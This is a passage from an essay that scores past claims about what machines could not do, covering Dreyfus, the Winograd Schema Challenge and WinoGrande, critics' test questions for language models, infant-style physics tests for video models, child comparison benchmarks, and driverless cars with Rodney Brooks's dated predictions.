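Dreyfus also made a much broader claim about digital computers in general. He sorted intelligent activities into four areas and called one of them "totally intractable" for digital computers. That area included everyday life, natural language and the recognition of varied or distorted patterns. He thought progress there would have to wait for a completely different sort of machine, of which the brain was the only known example. He put chess and go in another area, where he expected computers to achieve only a little, and wrote that "the boundary is near".

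This broader claim proved wrong. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, and AlphaGo beat one of the best go players in 2016. The neural networks that label photographs and translate the pen passage also run on digital chips. In the lecture slides *Alchemy and AI*, Wollowski (2024) lists the four fields in which Dreyfus had found AI stagnating and says that neural networks now outperform people in all of them except problem solving.

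Dreyfus quoted the engineer Claude Shannon's hope for a computer that would work "in terms of patterns, concepts, and vague similarities". That is a fair description of a neural network, so a defender could say that Dreyfus came close to describing the design that succeeded. But he inferred that such a machine could not be digital, whereas engineers simulate neural networks on ordinary digital computers, an approach his paper did not consider. He later said that he had never called AI's achievements impossible. Armstrong and colleagues disregard this because the 1965 text strongly suggests a limit on what AI could achieve.

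Hubert Dreyfus took neural networks seriously when they became popular again. In a 1988 essay, he and his brother Stuart, an engineer, contrasted researchers who treated the mind as a manipulator of symbols with those who simulated neurons and relied on learning and statistics. They preferred the second approach, but doubted that a network would generalise as people do unless it had human needs and something like a human body. Hubert still held this view in the 1992 edition of his book, retitled *What Computers Still Can't Do*. The same doubt applies directly to language models, which have no bodies and learned most of what they know from text.

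### A test that statistics was supposed to fail

In 2011 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test of common sense that consists of pairs of sentences. Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern, in *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, published a fuller version the next year. The name honours Terry Winograd, whose 1972 thesis contains the original pair. The most famous pair is about a trophy:

- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too *big*.
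- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too *small*.

"It" refers to the trophy in the first sentence and the suitcase in the second. Only the last word differs, so a program that always picks the first noun, or the nearest one, gets exactly one of the two right. The test uses one randomly chosen sentence from each pair, so such tricks score 50% on average, no better than guessing. To do better, it seemed, a program would have to know that things fail to fit when they are too big or their container is too small.

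Levesque and colleagues took care to exclude pairs that a program could solve by association. In one rejected example, women stop taking pills because "they" are pregnant, or because "they" are carcinogenic. A program could solve this just by noticing that "pregnant" appears near "women" far more often than near "pills". In a proper pair, changing one key word changes the answer, even though the two alternatives, such as "given" and "received", appear in very similar contexts. The researchers therefore called the test "Google-proof" and thought that a large body of English text "would likely not help much". In Winograd's original pair, town councillors refuse demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence, or because "they" advocated it. Levesque and colleagues found it "wildly implausible" that statistics about "feared" and "advocated" could switch the answer.

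This was a claim about statistics as a method, and it had an unusually clear test, matching people. The rules of the eventual contest defined this as scoring at least 90% and no more than five points below the human score.

The Winograd Schema Challenge was held only once, in 2016, with a prize of $25,000 (Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz, *The First Winograd Schema Challenge at IJCAI-16*). The first round had 60 pronoun questions, taken mostly from published writing because good Winograd pairs are hard to invent. Of the six programs entered, two versions of one team's program got 58% after the organisers corrected a punctuation problem in the input, and the other four scored between 32% and 48%. In advance trials, 21 human participants gave the intended answer 91% of the time (Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz, 2016, *Human tests of materials for the Winograd Schema Challenge 2016*). The second round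 would have used true Winograd pairs, but no program qualified, so the organisers did not hold it.

Three years later, in 2019, machines beat the test. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) reports that Kocijan's own system reached 72.5% on the standard set of 273 sentences in May. Another group reached 89.0% on a related set in June, and a third reached 90.1% on the standard set in November.

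All three systems started from language models, which are networks trained to predict words in enormous amounts of text, and were then trained further on pronoun questions. A simple way to pose such a question to a language model is to replace the pronoun with each noun in turn and check which version the model assigns a higher probability.

The best score just passed the contest's threshold, and the claim failed after eight years. The systems got their knowledge from the statistics of text, an approach Levesque and colleagues had considered and dismissed.

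### What the authors made of the defeat

Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern, two of the three people who wrote the 2012 paper, also wrote the account of the test's defeat with Kocijan and others. They accept that machines have beaten the test, but not that machines have common sense. As they see it, the test was easy for people and easy to mark, but it failed to measure common sense, which was what mattered. They write that they were wrong to assume that because people use everyday knowledge to work out pronouns, a machine would have to do the same.

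Several colleagues had warned the challenge's designers. Kocijan and colleagues print an email from February 2011 in which Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, predicted that the challenge would produce "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" and no understanding. Another researcher, Ed Hovy, said that a smart graduate student could probably solve it, and Kocijan was a graduate student when he built his system.

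Kocijan and colleagues seem too generous in saying that Hofstadter was right. The 2019 systems did need special training on this kind of question, as he expected. But even if the underlying language models relied on a trick, it was a very general one, since they were not built for pronouns and were useful for many other tasks. Their successors soon did well on such questions after seeing only a few examples in the prompt.

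A more specific complaint is that the sentences contained clues to the answers. In one pair, a tree falls through the roof of a house, and the owner has to get "it" repaired in one sentence and removed in the other. People often repair roofs and seldom repair trees, so word association is enough to find the answer. Other researchers found 37 such sentences among the 273. These alone cannot explain the result, because a program that got all 37 right and guessed at the rest would score only about 57%. But there were also subtler clues, and when a group led by Yanai Elazar made the scoring stricter and removed more of the clues, the models' scores fell considerably.

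In *WinoGrande*, Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019) tried to build a version without clues. They paid people online to write tens of thousands of questions, and gave each writer a random topic to vary the sentences. They then used a language model to turn each question into a list of numbers, and trained 64 very simple programs to guess the answer from the numbers alone. If these programs got a question right too often, the researchers threw it out, because they took this as a sign that the question could be answered without common sense.

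In one question the filter discarded, a monkey loved playing with balls but ignored some blocks because he found "them" exciting. "Loved" and "exciting" are both positive words, so a program can choose the balls by matching the words' tone, without using any knowledge of monkeys or toys. A person writing questions one at a time would hardly notice this pattern recurring.

The filter cut about 47,000 questions to about 12,000. People answered 94% of such questions correctly. The best model got 79.1% after training on about 41,000 examples, and 59.4% after training on a small fraction of them. A model trained on WinoGrande set the 90.1% record on the original 273 sentences, but clues in those sentences probably explain part of the difference between 79% and 90%.

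Models took a few years to do well on the harder set, WinoGrande. Gevers, De Marez and colleagues (2025), in *WinoWhat*, cite a score of 87.5% for GPT-4 in 2023. They also reworded the questions in WinoGrande's validation set, and every model they tested did worse on the new versions. The largest Llama 2 model, from Meta, dropped from 78% to 70%, and the largest Gemma 2 model, from Google, dropped from 66% to 56%. They conclude that WinoGrande scores make models look better than they are.

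The drop is real but hard to interpret, because the wording and the measurement changed together and either could have lowered the scores. For the original questions, Gevers and colleagues added up the probabilities of the words that follow the blank. The reworded questions end with the blank, so for those the researchers used the probability of the answer itself. The models they tested were also well behind the best ones at the time. The researchers also found that 82 of the 1,267 original questions broke the rules, for example through bad grammar. That is about 6%, the same share that people get wrong, so 94% may be close to the highest meaningful score.

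### Claims made by example

From 2020 on, critics of language models often made their case with a single question they said a model could not answer. Such claims are much easier to score than Dreyfus's.

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn meaning. In their thought experiment, an octopus that taps a cable between two islanders can manage small talk, but fails when one of them, chased by a bear, asks how to make a weapon from some sticks. In an appendis, they reported that GPT-2 could not correctly complete "Three plus five equals", and wrote that they would expect the same of any pure language model. GPT-3, also a pure language model, could add two-digit numbers almost perfectly by May 2020, two months before they presented the paper.

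The bear example is less clear. GPT-4 can give sensible advice about bears and sticks, but OpenAI trained it on images and people's ratings of its answers as well as on text, and Bender and Koller's argument covered only systems that learn from form alone. Their general claim about meaning cannot be scored, because they wrote that a "sufficiently sensitive" test would expose any such system but did not describe the test.

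In August 2020, Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus, a psychologist and persistent critic of neural networks, published their questions for GPT-3. In one, the host of a dinner party wants to move a dining table through a doorway too narrow for it. GPT-3's answer was to cut up the door. By June 2022, a newer version's answer was to clear a path and turn the table, which Marcus and Davis marked as a success. But *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3* reports that the success rate over the whole set rose only from 45% to 50%.

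That figure depends on strict marking and an unusual choice of questions. One answer, about a restaurant that forgot the soup spoon, sensibly suggested asking the waiter for one, but Marcus and Davis marked it wrong because it added that a fork or a straw might do. They had also tested their questions beforehand on a game that ran on GPT-3 and dropped those it answered reasonably. The blogger Scott Alexander, who thought progress was much faster, retried six questions that GPT-3 had failed in 2020 and got four clearly correct answers. Marcus and Davis objected that retesting only the failures can reveal improvement but never decline, which is true. Their own set has a milder form of the same fault, because it began as a collection of things the model was bad at. They were describing GPT-3 as it stood, so we can measure how long machines took to answer the questions, but there is no forecast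 to score.

In a podcast interview in January 2022, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, predicted that a model trained on text, even a "GPT-5000", would never learn that pushing a table also moves an object resting on it. Everyone knows this, but LeCun believed that no text anywhere explains it. Fourteen months later, GPT-4 answered the question easily. GPT-4 had also learned from images, so the text-only models that DeepSeek released around the end of 2024 are a stricter test of his claim, and they answer it just as easily.

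Hofstadter and a colleague, David Bender, asked GPT-3 a different kind of trick question, and Hofstadter published the results in *The Economist* in June 2022. When they asked for the world record for walking across the English Channel, GPT-3 gave a time. It also gave a date when they asked when the Golden Gate Bridge had been transported across Egypt for the second time. Hofstadter concluded that GPT-3 had no idea that it had no idea what it was saying.

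*Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 Nonsense*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, offers a more ordinary explanation for GPT-3's silly answers. A student who is baffled by an exam question assumes that the teacher wants some answer and makes one up. GPT-3 had learned to continue text plausibly, and after one silly answer the plausible continuation is another. When a user called rictic told GPT-3 in advance to reply "yo be real" to nonsense, it picked out the nonsense questions.

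Davis was not convinced, because he suspected that GPT-3 was separating ordinary questions from unusual ones and would say "yo be real" to any question that was strange but meaningful. He also pointed out that people use such phrases for questions that nobody could be expected to answer, so he wrote a new prompt that gave the model a separate reply for those. His objection was a good one, since a prompt can make a model look more or less capable than it is. Nine months after Hofstadter's article, GPT-4 could reject premises like these without being warned about them.

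| Who and when | Item | First model known to answer it | Survival time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bender and Koller, July 2020 | "Three plus five equals" | GPT-3, May 2020 | None: false before publication |
| Bender and Koller, July 2020 | A weapon against a bear | GPT-4 at the latest, March 2023 | Under 3 years |
| Marcus and Davis, August 2020 | The table and the doorway | Newer GPT-3, by June 2022 | Under 2 years |
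| LeCun, January 2022 | The object on the pushed table | GPT-4 at the latest, March 2023 | 14 months at most |
| Hofstadter, June 2022 | Walking across the Channel | GPT-3 with a warning, 2022; GPT-4 without one, March 2023 | 9 months at most |

### Why did the examples fall so quickly?

One explanation is that text contains far more everyday knowledge than the critics supposed, and that a model can learn it even if it isn't stated anywhere. LeCun may well have been right that no book explains what happens to an object on a pushed table. But people constantly write about trays, trolleys, spilled coffee and tablecloth tricks, and a model predicts the next word in those passages better if it keeps track of which objects move together.

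The other explanation is that companies train their models on the critics' examples. The economist Gary Smith raised this suspicion in *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3* (2022). He had asked GPT-3 whether it was safe to walk downstairs backwards with his eyes closed, and the replies ranged from a plain no to assurances that there was nothing to worry about. One reply was a question about whether he had a TV. After he published such examples, he asked the question twice more, on March 18, and both times GPT-3 gave the same advice not to do it.

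OpenAI would not have needed to patch that answer by hand. In January 2022 it began offering versions of GPT-3 trained further on answers that about forty contractors had written or ranked, many of them in response to users' questions, so a critic's question could have entered the training that way. But the change went well beyond a few famous questions. In June 2022 Marcus and Davis noticed that GPT-3 had become steadier and less bizarre in general. When they and Alexander separately asked it about a lawyer who wears a bathing suit to court, the first fifteen words of the two answers were nearly identical. Alexander had also checked for patching by trying new questions similar to the published ones, and found no sign of it.

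Training on published examples can explain some of the models' success, but not all of it. Models have sometimes done well on famous questions and badly on new ones of the same kind. GPT-4 started to make mistakes when the researchers at the Bank for International Settlements changed the names and dates in the puzzle it had solved flawlessly. The sentences of the original Winograd test are widely available online, and Gevers and colleagues cite a finding that 58% of them appear in RedPajama, a large public collection of training text. But models also improved on WinoGrande, whose makers kept the test answers private. Only about 1% of its validation questions turned up online, and Gevers and colleagues found that memorisation had very little effect on the scores.

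SimpleBench is a better test of the difference, because its questions are new, mostly secret, and meant to trick models. The maker of the YouTube channel AI Explained released it in 2024, with more than 200 multiple-choice questions. In one of the public questions, Beth puts several batches of ice cubes into a frying pan that is cooking a crispy egg. The question gives the average number of cubes added per minute and asks how many whole cubes are in the pan at the end of the third minute. The answer is zero because the cubes have melted, though the question looks like an arithmetic problem.

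Nine people averaged 83.7% on the new trick questions. The leading model in the autumn of 2024, OpenAI's o1-preview, scored 41.7%, so models that had long since solved LeCun's table example still failed many of the new questions. In November 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 76.4%. Training on published examples can't account for most of that rise, since so few of the questions were public. Several stronger generations of models have appeared since, so the seven-point gap between the model and people in 2025 is a poor guide to the gap in late 2026.

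Any of these models could have said what happens to ice in a hot pan. The hard part was using that knowledge when the question looked like an arithmetic problem. This difficulty is quite close to the problem of relevance that Dreyfus described in 1965. He thought it would stop digital computers altogether, but for models that learn from examples, it has been a source of errors that better training reduces. Most of the improvement comes from what models learned from text. Published questions do end up in training data, but the improvement on unpublished questions is too large for that to be the main explanation.

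### Who changed their mind

Hofstadter changed his mind. In interviews in the summer of 2023, he described the success of language models as traumatic because it was overturning beliefs he had held for most of his life about how far off such machines were. He now feared they would soon far surpass people. He had not grown fonder of the technology, and that same summer he published an essay deploring GPT-4's attempt to write in his voice.

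Kocijan, Marcus and colleagues, who were behind the Winograd test, still consider common sense one of AI's major challenges, but they now doubt that any large set of short, similar questions can measure it. They would prefer tests in which models read a long document and answer freely, or carry out a new task from spoken or written instructions. They had earlier rejected a related idea, asking programs to explain their answers, because they could not see how to mark the explanations.

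Bender has not changed her position either, and in lecture slides from the generative AI years she still promises to explain why language models don't "understand". LeCun still thinks that text alone gives a machine a shallow grasp of the physical world. In late 2025 he announced that he was leaving Meta to start a company that would build systems able to learn how the world works from video and other sensory data.

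## Do machines pass the tests psychologists give to infants?

Before LeCun left Meta, his colleagues there built a network that learns from video instead of text. In early 2025, he and his colleagues gave it a machine version of an infant looking-time test. Researchers had been designing such tests since 2018, copying the scenes psychologists show to babies, such as a ball that rolls behind a screen and never comes out. Because a network does not get bored and look away, they needed a substitute for looking time.

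### From looking time to prediction error

The substitute is prediction error. Researchers show a video model a few frames, have it predict the next ones, and measure how far the prediction is from what the video actually shows. They repeat this along the whole video. A model that has learned that things go on existing behind screens should predict badly when a ball vanishes there. Xu and Cai (2026), in *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, give the comparison in its simplest form:

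*S* = *E*(impossible) − *E*(possible)

*E* is the model's prediction error on a video. The two videos in a pair are the same except for the impossible event. The model passes a pair if *S* is above zero, and its score is the percentage of pairs it passes, so guessing gives 50%.

In the Meta study, *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (Garrido, Ballas and colleagues, 2025), the model's highest error on videos about object permanence averaged 0.61 when the event was impossible and 0.577 when it was possible. If these averages were the errors on a single pair, *S* would be 0.61 − 0.577 = 0.033, which is a pass. The errors have no natural unit, and some videos are harder to predict for reasons unrelated to physics. Fast objects, for example, raise the error on both videos of a pair. Some researchers therefore divide *S* by the sum of the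 two errors, which here gives 0.033 / 1.187, or about 0.028.

The choice of videos matters as much as the formula. In *IntPhys*, the first of the main tests, most scenes come as sets of four videos. In each video, one or two objects are in view, a screen rises and hides them, and one or two objects are there when it drops. Two of the videos are possible because the number of objects stays the same, and two are impossible because one object becomes two or two become one. All four use the same frames in different combinations, so no single frame shows whether a video is possible. Levesque's pronoun pairs had a similar design, in which changing one word reversed the answer.

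### From 98% to near chance

Riochet, Ynocente Castro and colleagues (2018), in *IntPhys*, trained two networks on 21 hours of simulated video that contained only possible events. When an object vanished in plain view, the better network had a higher error on the impossible videos than on the possible ones 93% of the time. When the object vanished behind a screen, this fell to 48%, no better than guessing. Object permanence concerns hidden objects, so the networks failed the part of the test that measures it.

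DeepMind's model PLATO did better. In *Intuitive physics learning in a deep-learning model inspired by developmental psychology* (2022), Piloto, Weinstein and colleagues trained it on 300,000 short simulated videos, which they estimate as 52 days of visual experience, and tested it on five ideas from infant research. It scored 89% on continuity (objects don't jump from place to place), 73% on inertia, 72% on solidity, 68% on objects persisting and 66% on objects keeping their properties. Without further training, it also passed a simulation of Baillargeon's swinging screen on 97% of the scenes in one version and 79% in another.

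PLATO keeps a separate description of each object, as some psychologists think babies do. A comparison network that described the whole scene at once did no better than chance on three of the five ideas. But the researchers gave PLATO an outline of each object and matched the outlines from one frame to the next. Riochet and colleagues had deliberately scrambled those matches in their own data because they considered tracking objects through time part of the problem. PLATO was therefore given some of the answer, though it still had to learn the rest, since an untrained version with the same help failed completely.

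Meta's model, V-JEPA, gets no such help. It learns by filling in missing parts of ordinary videos, predicting a compressed description of each part instead of the exact pixels. Its training set had about two million clips, including some 15 years of footage from instructional videos on subjects such as cooking. Garrido and colleagues reported that it scored 98% on IntPhys, 66% on GRASP (a broader set of simulated scenes) and 62% on InfLevel (which uses film of real objects). A smaller version trained repeatedly on only 128 hours of footage still scored more than 70% on IntPhys. A network that predicted pixels scored close to chance on all three tests, as did two multimodal models, including Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro.

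The two lower scores, on GRASP and InfLevel, need some qualification because Garrido and colleagues picked the number of frames the model saw before predicting that gave the best score for each physical property. They point out that nobody tells infants which property an experiment is about. *Time-JEPA* (2026) used one fixed setting on part of GRASP and reported 50.7% for the original V-JEPA, compared with 57.8% for a version trained further with physical measurements. V-JEPA was also at chance on collisions and solidity, which depend on how objects affect each other.

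Even so, V-JEPA counts against the view that a machine needs built-in knowledge of objects. Many AI researchers had reached that view because Elizabeth Spelke and other psychologists hold that babies are born with some core knowledge of objects. V-JEPA had no built-in objects and passed IntPhys. Built-in objects may still help, since PLATO, which has them, scored 73% on inertia in its own test videos, while the four V-JEPA models that Xu and Cai tried on those videos all scored below 50%. However, PLATO had trained on videos in the same style.

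Four months after the 98% result, another group at Meta, including several of the same people, published a harder test, *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025). It has 1,416 videos of about ten seconds each, with realistic lighting and scenery. In one scene, a silver ball rolls down a path. It should bounce off a brick obstacle if one is in the way and otherwise keep rolling. In some scenes the camera turns away and back again, so that objects go out of sight.

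| | IntPhys | IntPhys 2 |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 98.3% | 53.8% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2% | 57.5% |
| Cosmos (Nvidia) | 85.4% | 49.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.4% | 55.6% |
| Adults | 53% to 82%, judging single videos | 96.4% |

The models' scores are close to 50%, even though they are the best of about a dozen runs with different settings. V-JEPA got only 52% on the easiest videos, which have simple surroundings and brightly coloured shapes, so the realistic scenery is probably not the main difficulty. Memory is a more likely one, because V-JEPA takes in three or four seconds at a time, and objects in the new test stay hidden for longer than in the older ones.

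The adults' scores also changed a lot. For the first test, Riochet and colleagues paid people online a dollar each to rate 40 videos, and those people got 18% to 47% of the answers wrong, depending on the property and on whether the event happened behind a screen. Garrido and colleagues found that V-JEPA matched or beat these low scores. For IntPhys 2, three people watched each video, and the majority answer counted.

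### Scores from 2026

For networks that learn from video, the newer figures mostly come from a different procedure. Researchers train a small program to sort possible from impossible videos, using labelled examples and the network's internal description of each video. This is easier than the infant test because babies get no labelled examples. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) reports between about 55% and 68% on IntPhys 2 for every network it covers, including some that generate video. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026) reports 78% for V-JEPA 2, but the score falls to about 18% when the program is given only a single frame. Guessing on a yes-or-no question would score about 50%, so the paper must use a stricter scoring method, which makes its 78% hard to compare with the other figures.

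Gemini 2.5 Flash, the only multimodal model in the table, is old by now. Bordes and colleagues also had to work around its sampling of one frame per second, which could easily miss a brief event. Multimodal models improved very quickly on BabyVision's picture puzzles in 2026 and could do the same here. If they do, memorised answers are unlikely to be the reason, at least on the hardest 344 videos, because the correct answers are private and models can be scored only by submitting to Meta's *Leaderboard*.

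### Does a large error mean surprise?

A model may predict a video badly for reasons unrelated to whether the event it shows is possible. *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* (Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev, 2026) tested this with simulated videos of a falling ball. The ball fell toward either a solid platform or a gap, and either stopped at that height or kept falling. Stopping is physically possible only with the platform, and falling further is possible only with the gap.

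V-JEPA 2's error depended on how the ball moved, not on whether the movement was possible. Its average error was larger when the ball stopped, both over the gap and with the platform in place. The result over the gap looks like an understanding of gravity, but with the platform in place, the model predicted a ball passing through a solid object better than a ball coming to rest. Hristov and colleagues also used separate scenes to set a cut-off for calling a video impossible, and this cut-off wrongly flagged about 69% of the possible videos.

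This bias cannot explain V-JEPA's 98%. In a set of matched videos, the same movement is possible in one and impossible in another, so a model that was always bad at predicting that an object would stop would score 50%. The bias might explain some of the scores near 50%.

To see where in the picture the error arises, Xu and Cai marked the place and moment of each violation in 150 pairs of PLATO's test videos, then compared the error there with the error over the whole video. For a small V-JEPA model at an early stage of training, the two measures gave different results on 43 pairs, or 28.7%. The model passed 66 pairs by the whole-video measure, but in 19 of those the error at the violation gave the wrong result, so the model had passed because of something elsewhere in the scene. Another 24 pairs counted as failures by the whole-video measure but had the right result at the violation.

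Infant researchers have the same problem. Xu and Cai cite a 2016 study in which babies' sensitivity to unexpected events showed in which parts of a scene they looked at, but not in their total looking time.

### Expectations about people

IntPhys was the first evaluation in Machine Common Sense, a programme that DARPA, the US military's research agency, announced in October 2018. Half of the programme aimed to build systems with the abilities of children up to 18 months old, covering objects, places and people. The other half aimed to build a system that could answer everyday questions after reading the web. Language models soon came close to human scores on many of the question sets for that half.

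The half about infants has no such clear result. The programme's evaluations included passive tests like IntPhys and active ones, in which a simulated agent had to find a ball in a room by looking behind or inside things. Its best-documented results are for single abilities, and nobody has shown one of its systems matching an 18-month-old across all three areas. DARPA set this as a goal but did not predict that it would be met, so it can't be scored as a claim.

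The programme also supported the best-known test of what babies expect from other people, the Baby Intuitions Benchmark, which Kanishk Gandhi, Gala Stojnić, Brenden Lake and Moira Dillon published in 2021. It consists of simple animations, seen from above, in which a shape moves around a small world as if it wanted something. In one task, the shape repeatedly goes to the same one of two objects, and then the objects swap places. If the shape's goal is that object, it should go to the object's new place, and it would be surprising if it went to the old place, where the other object now is. Other tasks show whether a shape takes the shortest route or removes a barrier in its way.

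The group also showed the animations to babies, which most designers of machine tests don't do. In results published in 2023, 11-month-olds expected the shapes to seek objects rather than places and to take efficient routes. The neural networks, trained on thousands of similar animations, did not show the same expectations.

In 2022, Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues had already reported nearly perfect scores on most of the test's tasks with a different kind of program. It assumes from the start that agents have goals and avoid unnecessary effort, then works out which goal best explains what it has seen. Also in 2022, Alice Hein and Klaus Diepold found that a newer type of network, a video transformer, matched the babies' expectations more closely than the earlier networks had, but relied partly on quirks of its training data. Programs with built-in assumptions were therefore ahead on goals, although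 a network had learned about hidden objects without them.

### How firm are the infant findings?

Comparing machines with babies is only useful if psychologists are right about what babies do, and later studies have not confirmed some well-known findings. In 2007, Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom showed babies a wooden shape with eyes that was struggling to climb a hill. One character pushed it up and another pushed it back down. Offered a choice between the two characters, 14 of 16 ten-month-olds and all 12 six-month-olds reached for the helper. The study became standard evidence that babies judge others' behaviour before they can talk.

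In 2024, ManyBabies, a network of laboratories that repeats infant experiments on a large scale, published its attempt to repeat the 2007 study. Thirty-seven laboratories on five continents tested 1,018 babies between five and a half and ten and a half months old, and 567 gave usable results. Of those who saw the helper and the hinderer, 49.3% chose the helper. The preference may be weaker than the 2007 study suggested, appear later, or not exist. An engineer who had built a machine to match the 2007 result would have given it a preference for helpers that babies of that age may not have.

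Claims that toddlers under two understand false beliefs are also in doubt, because several groups could not repeat the original experiments. The evidence on hidden objects is considerably stronger, since many laboratories have found it with different scenes and methods. Researchers still disagree about how much of it reflects knowledge, and about the age at which infants have that knowledge. Riochet and colleagues put object permanence at two to four months, while Piaget, who judged by whether babies searched for hidden objects, put its beginnings at eight or nine months.

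The scores are also hard to compare because an infant study averages over a group, and it can succeed even if many of the babies show no effect. Suppose 18 of 24 babies, or 75%, look longer at the impossible event. Psychologists would call this a clear result, since chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven only about 2% of the time. A video model that was right on 75% of pairs would look mediocre beside adults at 96%. But the first 75% is a share of babies and the second is a share of video pairs. Nobody knows what a five-month-old would score on IntPhys, so some of the models that researchers describe as falling short of infants might not fall short.

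### Giving children and models the same questions

Older children can answer questions, so researchers can compare them with models directly. *LEVANTE-bench* (Tan, Cardinal and colleagues, 2026) compared models with 1,547 children aged five to twelve in Colombia, Canada and Germany, using six kinds of multiple-choice question that psychologists had already checked for reliability. None were infants, but the sample is far larger than the three children in KidVis or the eighty in BabyVision.

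The models did well on vocabulary, sentence comprehension and mathematics. Two of the three leading commercial models in the study, GPT 5.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, made no mistakes on the mathematics questions used to compare difficulty. Every model scored near chance on mental rotation, in which a child sees a shape and chooses which of two others is the same shape rotated rather than its mirror image. None did very well at choosing the missing picture in a pattern.

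Models and children also found different questions hard. Compared with the models, children were better at addition and worse at fractions, and the models had the most trouble with counting things in a picture. Children found flat shapes easier to rotate than solid ones, while models found solid shapes easier. In mathematics, sentence understanding and questions about other people's beliefs and feelings, the smallest models made mistakes similar to those of the less able children, who were often younger. On vocabulary and patterns, the resemblance was not consistently linked to the children's ability.

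The mental rotation result may not last. Tan and colleagues note that networks built to rotate shapes do it very well, so the weakness is in these general-purpose models, not machine vision as a whole. Tan and colleagues also resized every image to 512 by 512 pixels. On BabyVision, a better choice of image size and a second look raised scores a great deal, and the same changes might help here.

The wording of a question also made a large difference. One small model scored between 40.5% and 59.5% on the stories about beliefs and feelings, depending only on its instructions.

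## Can machines move, handle objects and drive as people do?

These tests only require a child to look, point or answer, but Moravec's comparison with a one-year-old was about mobility as well as perception. Engineers still struggle to get a robot to cross an untidy room and fetch a toy, as a toddler can. Claims about such skills are easier to score in one respect, because anyone can see whether the car arrived or the shirt got folded, but it can be harder to see whether a person was helping the machine.

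### A left turn across traffic

In their 2004 book *The New Division of Labor*, the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane argued that computers do well at tasks whose rules people can write down. They used driving as an example of a task whose rules people can't write down. A driver turning left across oncoming traffic has to judge the speed of several cars, watch for pedestrians and guess what everyone else will do. Levy and Murnane found it "hard to imagine discovering the set of rules" that would reproduce the driver's behavior.

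In March 2004 DARPA held a race for driverless vehicles over 142 miles of the Mojave Desert, and the best of them got less than eight miles. That result seemed to support the claim that machines cannot drive as people do. In *My Dated Predictions*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks (2018) recalls an earlier success on an easier road. In 1987 Ernst Dickmanns and his team in Munich had a van drive itself for 20 kilometres along a public freeway at 90 kilometres an hour, while the people inside kept their hands off the controls.

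Google announced in October 2010 that its cars had driven 140,000 miles on public roads, with someone at the wheel ready to take over. Cars with nobody in them appeared around Phoenix in late 2017. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, opened driverless rides there to the public in October 2020. Left turns remained a problem for some time, and in 2018 local residents complained to reporters about how long the cars hesitated.

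If Levy and Murnane meant that people would continue to do the driving, their claim was true for at most 16 years. Their narrower claim about rules has held up better, because nobody ever wrote down the full set of rules for a left turn. Engineers wrote many rules for the early self-driving cars, but the cars also rely on networks that learn from examples to recognise other road users and predict what they will do.

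### Waymo in late 2026

*Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Waymo now gives more than half a million rides a week. Over 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, the company counted 82% fewer injury crashes than it would expect from comparable human drivers, and 95% fewer crashes causing a serious injury or death. Waymo (2026) estimates that its cars avoided 841 injury crashes. Together, the 82% and 841 figures imply that human drivers would have had about 1,025 injury crashes over the same distance, and that Waymo's cars had about 185.

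Waymo counts its own crashes, but federal safety authorities also receive its crash data. Waymo's research, including work with the reinsurance company Swiss Re, has been peer reviewed, according to Quartz (2026). The comparison has limits, though. It uses human crash rates for surface streets, so it is of little use for freeways, and the cars drive only on roads the company has already mapped. Bryan Reimer of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) told Sataua that the software keeps changing, so older versions drove many of those miles. Deaths are also too rare for a firm comparison. American drivers average a little over one death per 100 million miles, so 270 million miles would normally include only about three.

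Waymo has recently had the most trouble on freeways. On November 5, 2026, three of its cars drove into an active construction closure on Route 101 south of San Francisco. In a separate incident, a car tried to get around highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately holding back traffic. On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety". The company then paused driverless freeway rides everywhere, for the second time in 2026. It says nobody was hurt and nothing was hit. Waymo had been offering freeway rides in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

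These cars could steer and brake well, but they failed to interpret how other people were using the road, which is closer to common sense than to motor skill. Any learner driver knows, for example, not to overtake a row of police cars that is deliberately slowing traffic.

The people who promised driverless cars have a much worse record than the sceptics. Brooks keeps a chart of twenty predictions that car and technology executives had made by 2017. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) reports that eighteen had fallen due and none had come true, even late.

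### Brooks's dated predictions

Brooks ran a robotics laboratory at MIT and co-founded iRobot, which makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner. On January 1, 2018, he published several dozen predictions about cars, robots and space travel, and promised to score them in public every January until 2050, when he will be 95. Most have a "no earlier than" date, a few also have a "by" date, and some are marked "not in my lifetime", meaning not before 2050.

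Brooks had a rough rule for choosing the dates. If nobody has shown a technology in a laboratory, it is a long, long way off. If only prototypes exist, it is still a long way off. If people already use some version at scale and the remaining work is gradual improvement, it may come fairly soon. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* (Brooks, 2026), he estimates that a new research idea takes ten to twenty years to produce a solid laboratory demonstration.

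In July 2026 he went through the whole list again in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks, 2026).

| Prediction of January 2018 | Date | Brooks's verdict in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | Not before 2028 | Right, called early |
| Driverless taxis that pick up and drop off anywhere, in part of one major US city | Not before 2032 | Open: Waymo's do not count |
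| Dexterous robot hands generally available | Between 2030 and 2040 | Open: very slow progress |
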